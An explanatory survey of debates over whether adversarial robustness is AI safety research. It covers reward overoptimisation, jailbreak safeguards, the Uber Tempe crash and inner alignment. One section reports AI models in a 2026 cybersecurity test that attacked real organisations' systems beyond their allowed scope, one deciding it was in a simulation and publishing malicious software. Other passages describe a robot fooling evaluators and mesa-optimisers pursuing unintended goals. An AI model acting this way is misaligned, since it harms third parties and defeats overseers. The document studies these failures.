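Hendrycks had already explained in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #167* (2021) that he and his co-authors had avoided the term "AGI", which he thought would put off most academics, and had only hinted at existential risks or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe". He wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety. He hoped to attract them with interesting problems and the prospect of prestige, and did not expect philosophical arguments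 to persuade them. He also asked people worried about long-term risks to stop sneering at those who worked on problems such as adversarial attacks.

He then explained how each problem related to existential risk. He argued for work on rare events because a powerful agent that became unreliable in an extreme situation might start pursuing the wrong goal very effectively. He thought adversarial robustness mattered mainly because an AI system might otherwise exploit errors in another system that represents human values.

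"Unsolved Problems" itself connects adversarial robustness to learned objectives in its alignment part, which includes the problem of making learned reward functions robust to systems that would exploit their errors. The paper leaves existential risk mostly implicit, although its appendix rates importance by the risk of permanent catastrophe. The newsletter made the concern explicit on 20 October 2021, within weeks of the paper. Many researchers who took up the problems may still have had no view on whether their work would reduce existential risk, so their papers cannot be counted as support for the claim that it would.

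### Agendas of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers no longer treated robustness as one of the main parts of safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks by what causes the harm. In misuse, a user deliberately has the system do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms the system causes without realising it, and structural risks arise from interactions between many people, organisations or systems. The paper covers harms large enough to affect humanity as a whole and concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

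Most failures from distributional shift would count as mistakes, which Shah and colleagues leave out of scope. In their example, an agent that runs a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. "Concrete Problems" had used a very similar agent in 2016 to show the danger of silent failure on unfamiliar data. Shah and colleagues argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, greatly reduces mistakes when there is no adversary, and that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they acknowledge that this is partly because they set such a high bar for severe harm. To limit harm from AI mistakes, they briefly recommend making systems more capable, avoiding uses with extreme stakes, using software to check actions before the system takes them, and releasing systems gradually.

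The 2021 argument about tail risk is a reason not to set mistakes aside. If losses are long-tailed, most of the expected harm may come from rare mistakes, which testing is bad at finding. The comparison with people is also less reassuring than it looks, because thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same time. Still, long-tailed losses alone don't explain how an accident such as a power cut would become a disaster for humanity, and the 2021 agenda did not show how this would happen without an adversary or a wrong goal.

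The 2025 approach still includes adversarial robustness, mostly under misuse. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and it has to withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round that training. Red teams, who attack a system to test it, may get full knowledge of the defences to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might make. Researchers on image classifiers had learned to test defences this way after attackers broke many of them. Under misalignment, Shah and colleagues use "robust training" to mean working out where a model needs oversight during training so that it reliably does what its developers want. This is close to the old problem of distributional shift, but they are concerned that the model will learn a wrong goal rather than give a wrong label.

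A broader group of more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Robustness does not appear in any chapter or section title, and the glossary does not define it. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark were on the planning committee, and the glossary explains verification and validation with almost the same questions as their 2015 priorities.

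The agenda groups research by stage of a system's life and has no separate heading for robustness, which is relevant at every stage. Engineers measure it before release, try to build it in, and watch for its limits afterwards. Song and colleagues want systems to be "trustworthy, reliable and secure", and they define control as keeping a system's behaviour on course despite disturbances. They also drew on earlier work by Hendrycks, who contributed to the agenda, as did Steinhardt.

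The Singapore group took its model of defence in depth, in which each layer of protection may catch what another misses, from the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. "Unsolved Problems" had recommended layers for the same reason, comparing them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. The more than 90 contributors listed in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) include Russell, as well as Tom Dietterich and David Duvenaud, who had helped to organise the reliability workshops of 2016, but the list does not show how much weight robustness carries in the report.

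*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds a fourth area, resilience, which covers hardening society and responding to incidents. This extends what Hendrycks and colleagues began with systemic safety. In the wet-floor formula, resilience reduces society's vulnerability, whereas robustness in 2021 meant reducing the model's.

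## The arguments for counting robustness as safety research

Supporters have given four main arguments that robustness research makes AI safer. Critics have answered that much of this research is ordinary engineering, or that it guards against attacks nobody would bother to make.

### Present failures and growing autonomy

"Concrete Problems" argues that machine-learning systems already fail in ways researchers can reproduce and measure, and that the same kinds of failure will do more harm as systems act with less supervision. On this argument, reducing these failures now is safety research, whatever one thinks about superintelligent machines. Amodei and colleagues thought accidents could be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion too speculative.

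"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) cited three trends that made work on safety problems more necessary. The first was the growing promise of reinforcement learning, in which an agent interacts closely with its environment. The second was that agents and their environments were becoming more complex. The third was that systems were gaining autonomy. A machine that controls an industrial process can do harm that people may be unable to correct, whereas a speech recogniser only gives its user text to check.

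Much evidence shows that present systems fail. Some speech recognisers are overconfident, for example, and some agents walk into lava. It is less certain that these weaknesses will persist. Speech recognisers trained on varied recordings now give reasonably accurate confidence scores in moderate noise. Adversarial examples have lasted longer: eight years after Szegedy and colleagues described them, DeepMind's best network for small photographs still misclassified a third of the pictures under attack. The argument for counting robustness as safety research is therefore stronger for hostile inputs and severe shifts than for mild shifts.

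The argument also assumes that errors will become harder to undo. Amodei and colleagues accepted that developers of simple systems can often fix a faulty objective without much damage. For example, a company whose advertising program gets caught in a feedback loop loses some revenue and replaces the program. But they expected such fixes to become harder with agents that act over longer periods.

### When one failure is too many

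If a single failure could be disastrous, a low average error rate is not enough. Ordinary tests cannot rule out rare failures, so engineers need methods that look for the worst case. Uesato and colleagues made this argument in 2018 using the example of an imaginary car company. In the introduction to their 2019 interview with Pushmeet Kohli, Wiblin and Harris argued more generally that even a small probability of failure is unacceptable if one mistake by an autonomous system can have very large consequences.

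Kohli gave the example of a transcription program that is good enough for most purposes but that nobody would rely on at the United Nations if a wrong word could start a war. He also warned developers against hoping that nobody will run into a known defect, because someone will run into it by chance or an adversary will find it.

The premises are hard to dispute, but they support safety engineering in general, not only research on robust models. Engineers can also keep any single error from being disastrous by requiring a person's approval, adding a simple guard, or keeping AI out of the most dangerous uses. Worst-case methods cover only a stated set of inputs, so a proof that small pixel changes cannot alter an image's label does not cover the changes caused by fog.

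### Rewards and monitors as targets

Training favours any behaviour that a learned reward scores too highly, so the reward has to be robust to inputs that exploit its errors. Amodei and colleagues argued this in 2016. Hendrycks and his co-author later added that systems that monitor for destructive behaviour must also withstand adversaries.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights) to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and used the gold model to check whether the answers were actually improving.

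They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model's own weights change to raise the proxy's score. In both cases the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

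best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to the data. Roughly, α is how fast the answers improve at first, and β is how strongly over-optimisation reduces that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5, then falls, and at d = 5 the answers are no better than before optimisation. Halving β doubles the peak score and doubles the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

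Larger reward models had a smaller β. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. More surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, although the researchers tried only these two sizes. A penalty on KL divergence, a common precaution, worked no better than stopping early.

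Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to distributional shift. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training comparisons, and the proxy then keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise followed bell curves of equal width, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of real improvement on average, so the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues interpreted the smaller β of larger reward models as greater robustness.

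This is good evidence that optimisation finds the errors in a learned reward without any attacker. It doesn't show what would happen if a system deliberately manipulated its reward model, because these language models were not capable enough to try. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold in that case.

Their experiment also left out errors in the human judgements that a real reward model learns from. In earlier work on human feedback, a robotic hand fooled its human evaluators by only appearing to grasp a ball. A reward model could reproduce such mistaken judgements perfectly, resist every attack and still reward the wrong behaviour. Hendrycks and his co-author wrote that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimise, but that is true only if the model represents those values correctly.

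Later studies found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much preference data helps. They had a 70-billion-parameter model judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its judgments. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to the data fitted far worse.

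If this holds for human judgements, which the study did not use, collecting more of them is a slow way to make a reward model withstand heavy optimisation. That is a reason to look for other methods. The theory in the same paper is less encouraging, because it limits the possible gain however developers train the proxy. But it assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so the proxy can learn nothing about answers that nobody compared. Real reward models do generalise to new answers, though imperfectly.

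### Reliability as part of building a system

Kohli argued that work on reliability is part of building AI. Developers are supposed to make systems that do their job, and a system that fails on inputs it will receive does not do its job. Wiblin added a comparison he had heard elsewhere, that nobody employs some people to build bridges and others to stop them falling down, and Kohli agreed.

Kohli compared two drivers, one of whom wears a seatbelt. The seatbelt hardly matters over one kilometre, but on a journey round the world the driver wearing it is more likely to finish. If the chance of a serious crash is one in a million per kilometre, it is about 4% over 40,000 kilometres. He concluded that safety work makes ambitious uses of AI possible and is not a burden on developers.

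The argument gives developers a good reason to care about robustness, but it weakens the case for calling such work safety research. Wiblin and Harris mention Stuart Russell's suggestion that, if this view is right, it may be time to drop the term "AI safety research". Kohli agreed that improvements in capability generally make systems safer. A funder might reasonably expect companies to pay for robustness themselves when customers can notice failures before they buy, since customers avoid products that fail. Companies have less reason to pay to prevent very rare failures, or failures that mostly hurt people other than the customer.

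### Robustness and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score per model. They weighted the benchmarks so that this score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

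Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 79% for MT-Bench, which scores answers by how well they match human preferences. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's opinion, had a correlation of −67% with capability, so more capable models tended to do worse.

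Adversarial robustness correlated strongly with capability on static tests, which use a fixed collection of difficult inputs, but relatively little on dynamic tests, in which an attack adapts to the model. This makes sense because a better model can learn to handle a fixed collection, while an adaptive attack searches for whatever weaknesses remain.

Calibration results were similarly mixed. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, had a correlation of 95.5% with language models' accuracy, because it partly measures accuracy. A measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 20%. Researchers who use the Brier score could therefore mistake a gain in accuracy for progress toward models that signal their own failures, a goal that "Concrete Problems" proposed.

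These results answer part of the objection that robustness is ordinary capability work. Building more capable models did not reliably make them resist adaptive attacks, so that resistance requires separate work. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the study, had already argued that general progress barely helps adversarial robustness. Adversarial training also lowers image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images, which a researcher interested only in capability would not want. But Hendrycks and his co-author thought that adversarial examples written by people seemed to improve language models in general, and Gao and colleagues found that enlarging a reward model made it more robust.

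A correlation also cannot show what matters for safety. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A car's ability to see pedestrians is essential to safety, even though it might improve with every general advance in computer vision. Their test is more useful for deciding where extra research would achieve something that general progress would not.

### Small changes and real attackers

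Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that the usual research on defences did not match any real threat. Goodfellow was one of them. They found well over fifty papers with much the same rules: an attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They then looked for real systems that someone would want to attack, and sorted them by what the attacker could submit:

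| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | No compelling example found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to avoid detection |
| Anything that seems normal to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries the attacker's content | Spam or malicious software |
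| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Papers often used the example of a stop sign altered so slightly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. They doubted that a classifier was worth having if it resisted tiny changes but classified ordinary signs less accurately. The usual limits on the size of a change were also a poor measure of what people notice, since moving a whole picture by one pixel looks subtle but counts as a large change.

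They criticised only research that claimed to improve security, and accepted that there were other reasons to study small changes to inputs. One such reason, according to Hendrycks and his co-author, is that images, where attacks are strongest, are a good place to practise.

The record only weakly supports this reply for defences, because resistance to one kind of image change often did not carry over even to another. Testing methods have carried over better. For example, people who test a language model's safeguards may get full knowledge of how those safeguards work, as with image classifiers.

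### Safeguards on language models

Language models face real attackers of the sort that Gilmer and colleagues thought research should start from. Some users try to get dangerous help from chatbots trained to refuse it. Developers can add classifiers, which are separate models that block harmful requests and answers. The attacker can write anything that leads to the forbidden help, much as a spammer can write anything that delivers the advertisement.

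Robustness clearly serves safety when a classifier screens for harmful requests. A classifier that recognises only openly harmful requests is little use against people who disguise theirs. It is also a monitor that some people want to evade, and when the requests concern biological weapons, even one failure may be unacceptable.

To judge such a safeguard, developers need to know how many attacks still succeed and how many harmless requests it blocks. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests and 10 million harmless ones a day, and a classifier cuts the number of harmful requests that succeed from 800 to 50. If the classifier also blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests, it causes 50,000 wrongful refusals a day, or about 67 for each harmful answer it prevents. If it blocked only 0.05%, there would be about seven. Developers can accept more wrongful refusals if the classifier covers only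 a few very dangerous subjects.

The number of successful attacks also depends on the attacker. If the 50 successes come from a fixed list of known tricks, a patient attacker who studies the classifier may succeed much more often, as happened with many of the image defences.

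## Sociotechnical objections to equating safety with robustness

Researchers who take a sociotechnical view argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organisations and machines in which a model is used, so a robust model can still be part of an unsafe system. For example, a classifier that blocks dangerous requests may pass every test its developers set and still fail to protect people because the company has switched it off for some customers or because nobody reads its alerts.

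### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Roel Dobbe, a control engineer by training who works at Delft University of Technology, took this view from Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems such as spacecraft. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he applied her lessons to AI. The first is that reliable components are not enough for safety, since an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. Another is that operators' errors are a product of their work environment.

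Dobbe wants designers to start with the hazards of the whole system. They would then build what Leveson calls a safety control structure, meaning the people and machines that keep the system within safe limits and the information each of them needs. For a self-driving car being tested, one limit might be that a person or machine must always be ready to brake. Designers would have to ask who or what that is, what could distract them, and who would notice if they stopped paying attention.

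In 2016, Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by the point in the technical design where something went wrong. An accident that comes from the way several parts interact may have no such point, which challenges their classification. Varshney's engineering definition of safety, as the reduction of risk and of uncertainty about harm, is compatible with either view.

The argument is still current. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applied it to the International AI Safety Report, though he welcomed the report's mention of system safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, also draws on Leveson.

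### Raji and Dobbe's cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight, three of the five problems in the 2016 agenda, with real failures. Others were citing this short workshop paper by 2021. Raji and Dobbe did not re-examine distributional shift, so their argument applies to robustness only by extension.

Two of Raji and Dobbe's cases are fatal crashes of cars that were collecting data on public roads. One is the Uber crash described below. In the other, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky and neither braked nor warned the driver. He could have interrupted the system at any moment but was not ready to. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated both crashes, named overreliance on automation among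 the causes. Raji and Dobbe used the case to challenge the assumption that a safety feature protects people once it works technically.

In discussing side effects, Raji and Dobbe questioned a different assumption, that the designer means well and any harm is unintended. Netflix released viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe argued that companies sometimes know about such harms and accept them because the people harmed have less power. They also pointed to harm done in building a model, such as collecting millions of faces for face recognition or the poor pay of the people who label data.

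As their example for scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe chose a tool based on IBM's Watson that recommended cancer treatments. A cancer centre in Houston invested $62 million in it over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the tool relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug for tumours with a certain mutation, based on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines for lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe concluded that some tasks do not suit machine learning, whereas the agenda had treated scarce feedback as a technical problem.

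The Watson case supports the agenda more than they allowed. The patients were the same as before but the right treatment had changed, which is a form of distributional shift. The case is also weak evidence of harm, because the project closed before any doctor was confident enough to use the tool on patients. Four chosen cases can show that a vocabulary leaves things out, but not how often accidents have organisational causes. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of the field, cites their paper alongside the agenda it criticises.

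### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records how the software labelled the woman as the car approached:

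| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
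| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Two perception faults combined here. Each time the software changed the woman's label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators routinely encountered such people and trained for them.

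Greater robustness would have helped with the first fault. A stable label would have preserved the record of the woman's movement, but the label would also have needed to be correct, because the software expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But that version also kept the record of an object's movement when its label changed, and allowed for people crossing anywhere. The simulation therefore shows that better software could have prevented the crash, but not how much of the improvement came from a more robust model.

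The braking failed for other reasons. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back the brakes for one second, as designed. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The car gave her no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually.

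By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the one-second delay began, and at full braking it could have stopped in about 21. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed than the actual 39 mph.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British test centre got similar results on a track with a dummy. Making the model more robust would not have reversed either of Uber's decisions about braking, although fewer false alarms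 would have weakened the case for the delay.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB also cited research showing that people become worse at noticing a machine's failures as those failures become rarer. Suppose software misses one crossing pedestrian in 1,000 and the operator catches nine of every ten misses, so that together they miss one in 10,000. If engineers make the software ten times better, but the operator grows bored and catches only one miss in ten, together they miss about one in 11,000, and nearly all of the improvement is lost.

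A more robust model would not have changed how Uber or Arizona oversaw the testing. Uber had cameras facing its operators and could have noticed the operator's inattention, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second person in each car, which let it run more cars. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Arizona did not require developers to submit a safety plan before testing with an operator on board.

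Raji and Dobbe overstated the NTSB's finding when they wrote that the agency had declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause of the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against operator complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

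Even so, the crash fits Leveson's first lesson well. The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the brakes did what Uber had designed them to do. Better perception would probably have prevented this death, but an attentive operator or Volvo's automatic emergency braking might have prevented it too. Uber knew that its perception software was unfinished and would make mistakes, so safety depended on those backups. Teaching the software to recognise people crossing anywhere would have left the backups just as weak when it failed to recognise something else.

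### A misconfigured test in 2026

In a more recent case, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude language models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models were supposed to attack a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

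The earliest of the three incidents occurred in April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Neither company had known about the open connection. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal it sooner. The tests were meant to measure what the models could do, so they also left out the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. As in Tempe, the developer was testing a system that might do harm without the barrier that should have contained it.

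Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It has an interest in describing them that way, and press accounts differed. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the models "broke out" of their test environment, whereas Anthropic wrote that they had used an open path.

The organisational mistake explains how the models reached real systems, but what they did there depended partly on the model. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published one, which ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warned against reading much into a comparison of three isolated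 incidents.

### Who decides what counts as safe

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz asked who should set a system's limits, whereas the objections so far concern how to keep it within them. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they drew on the philosopher Ruth Chang to distinguish several accounts of vagueness in the relations between people's values. On one account, a correct ranking exists but people do not know it. On another, the relations themselves are fuzzy. On a third, the values cannot be compared.

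Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz preferred Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par". The choice between them may matter a great deal, but neither is better, so someone has to commit to one. This idea challenges the assumption that a correct specification already exists in the designer's mind or in users' feedback, and that engineers only have to write it down or learn it.

Uber's one-second delay involved a trade-off between risks. A car that brakes for every doubtful object jolts its passengers and may be hit from behind. Other drivers ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in about 18 months, although the figures do not show how often needless braking was to blame. Waiting to brake, however, puts pedestrians at greater risk. Uber's engineers decided how to balance these risks, and the pedestrians of Tempe had no say in the decision. A more robust model makes the trade-off less severe,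 but as long as it makes mistakes, someone has to decide which kind is worse.

This objection has limits. Nobody disputes that a car should avoid hitting people when it can, so engineers can work on recognising people without first settling every question of value.

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in the journal Science, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued more broadly that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. They rejected the assumption that technical researchers can define the problem by themselves. They wrote while the British government was planning a summit on AI safety and investing £100 million in a task force. According to the Stanford Center for Ethics in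 Society, a workshop that Lazar helped to organise noted that community advocacy groups were missing from much work on AI safety, but left open what their role should be.

Others objected to widening the term. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana called it absurd to put the survival of civilisation under the same heading as the diversity of people in generated pictures. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) takes the opposite view, that all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI deserve consideration on their merits. A funder could not use either definition to decide how to divide a budget. Lazar and Nelson's "only" is too strong if it means that technical work achieves nothing by itself, because the proofs for the aircraft networks ruled out certain errors without institutional reform.

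### How far the replies answer the charge

Amodei and colleagues limited their paper to accidents and endorsed work on fairness, privacy and policy as related problems. That is a fair response to the examples of Netflix and badly paid labelling, which were not accidents in the paper's sense, but not to the two car crashes. The crashes were accidents, yet the paper's categories do not cover unwatched recordings or a missing second operator. The paper also defines accidents as "unexpected". If crashes of unfinished software do not meet that condition, the definition leaves out many of the accidents that matter most in public testing.

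The 2021 agenda added systemic safety, which partly addresses the criticism, but the two problems it listed there were cybersecurity and better decisions by political leaders. Neither problem covers how a developer staffs and supervises its own tests, which mattered in both Tempe and Anthropic's evaluations.

Robustness researchers can also reply that a component may matter without being sufficient. This is right, and Raji and Dobbe's cases do not refute it. Perception was one of the things that failed in Tempe, and Uber's later software would probably have saved the woman's life even with a distracted operator. But this does not justify using a model's robustness score to measure the whole system's safety, because the score leaves out how people behave around the model. To account for that behavior, a carmaker would have to test the car and its operator together and count the pedestrians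 that both miss.

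## Alignment objections to equating safety with robustness

A carmaker that tests its cars and their operators together still assumes that the cars are heading for the right place. Alignment researchers, who study how to make a system pursue what its designers or users intend, object to this assumption because a system can handle every new input competently and still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a company trains a self-driving taxi to take passengers wherever they ask to go, but every passenger in training asks for the airport. The taxi might learn to cope with snow, roadworks and unfamiliar cities but drive everyone to the airport, and a test of its driving would not reveal the problem.

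### Christiano's definition of alignment

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) called an AI system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. The paper compared the system to a human assistant. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned if he bought them because he thought the employer liked apples. Learning more about the employer's tastes would make him a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

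Under Christiano's definition, a car that misreads a stop sign with stickers on it has no alignment problem, and most of the image research of the period did not address alignment. He chose a narrow definition because he thought broader ones included many problems that were less urgent and probably needed different techniques. He also admitted that his definition was "extremely imprecise", because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system. Researchers could measure accuracy under attack to a tenth of a percentage point but had no comparable test of what a system was trying to do. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific term "intent alignment" for the same idea.

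Christiano did not dismiss robustness research, and two months before he published the definition, he had argued that good average performance is not enough for powerful systems. He distinguished two kinds of failure. In a benign failure, a system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly, perhaps to an attacker's advantage. In a malign failure, it stays competent but uses its abilities for an unintended goal. He thought ruling out every benign failure was neither necessary nor possible, but he had some hope of ruling out malign ones.

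His proposed methods were adversarial training, verification and transparency (looking inside a model to see how it reaches its answers), and the first two came straight from robustness research. He acknowledged their weaknesses. If finding a model's Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years, but the model may fail in that 30th way much sooner once it is in use. One of his suggestions was to let the adversary alter some of the model's internal computation as well as its inputs, which would make failures easier to find. Verification has the familiar problem of finding a specification to verify.

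Other alignment researchers took up adversarial training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers it as a safeguard against models that only appear aligned during training. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) divided alignment into a low-stakes regime, where average performance is what matters, and a high-stakes regime, where a single action could be catastrophic. They proposed adversarial training for the high-stakes regime. These researchers wanted to use robustness methods against a different kind of failure.

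### How training can produce an objective of its own

A system trained on a correct reward might not aim for that reward, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues explained in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches through possible settings of a network's weights and keeps those that score well. Some settings might make the network itself carry out a search, for example by comparing possible plans and choosing the best. The programmers do not write the standard the network uses to decide which plan is best. Training selects that standard only for leading to good scores on the training tasks.

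Hubinger and colleagues called a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below"), and the objective it pursues the mesa-objective. They compared it to the human brain. Evolution selected brains for spreading genes, but people care about food, friendship and many other things, and some decide not to have children.

Why would training produce a network that searches, instead of one with a large stock of fixed habits? One reason is that search copes better with variety. Hubinger and colleagues expressed this in a toy model. Training has a total effort P to spend on N different situations, each of which needs its own solution. It can spend part of that effort, f(x), on building a planner that contributes x in every situation. Each situation then gets

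(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and building a planner that contributes 20 uses 900 of it. With 10 situations, fixed habits get 1,000 / 10 = 100 per situation, while the planner version gets 100 / 10 + 20 = 30. With 1,000 situations, fixed habits get 1 and the planner version gets 20.1. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that the model is very simplified, but it gives a reason to expect planners in systems that must handle a varied world. Training on varied data is a standard way to make systems robust, so by this argument it might also make learned objectives more likely.

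Hubinger and colleagues called the problem of making the learned objective match the training objective inner alignment. Outer alignment is the older problem of making the training objective match what people want. In one of their examples, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes, and all the doors in training are red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may skilfully find its way to the red objects. Training may fail to separate two objectives even when the reward distinguishes them. If a lamp lights ten seconds after someone presses a button, and the reward comes with the light, the timing shows that the reward is for the light. But an agent whose objective is button presses will behave exactly like one whose objective is light, and training selects only on behaviour.

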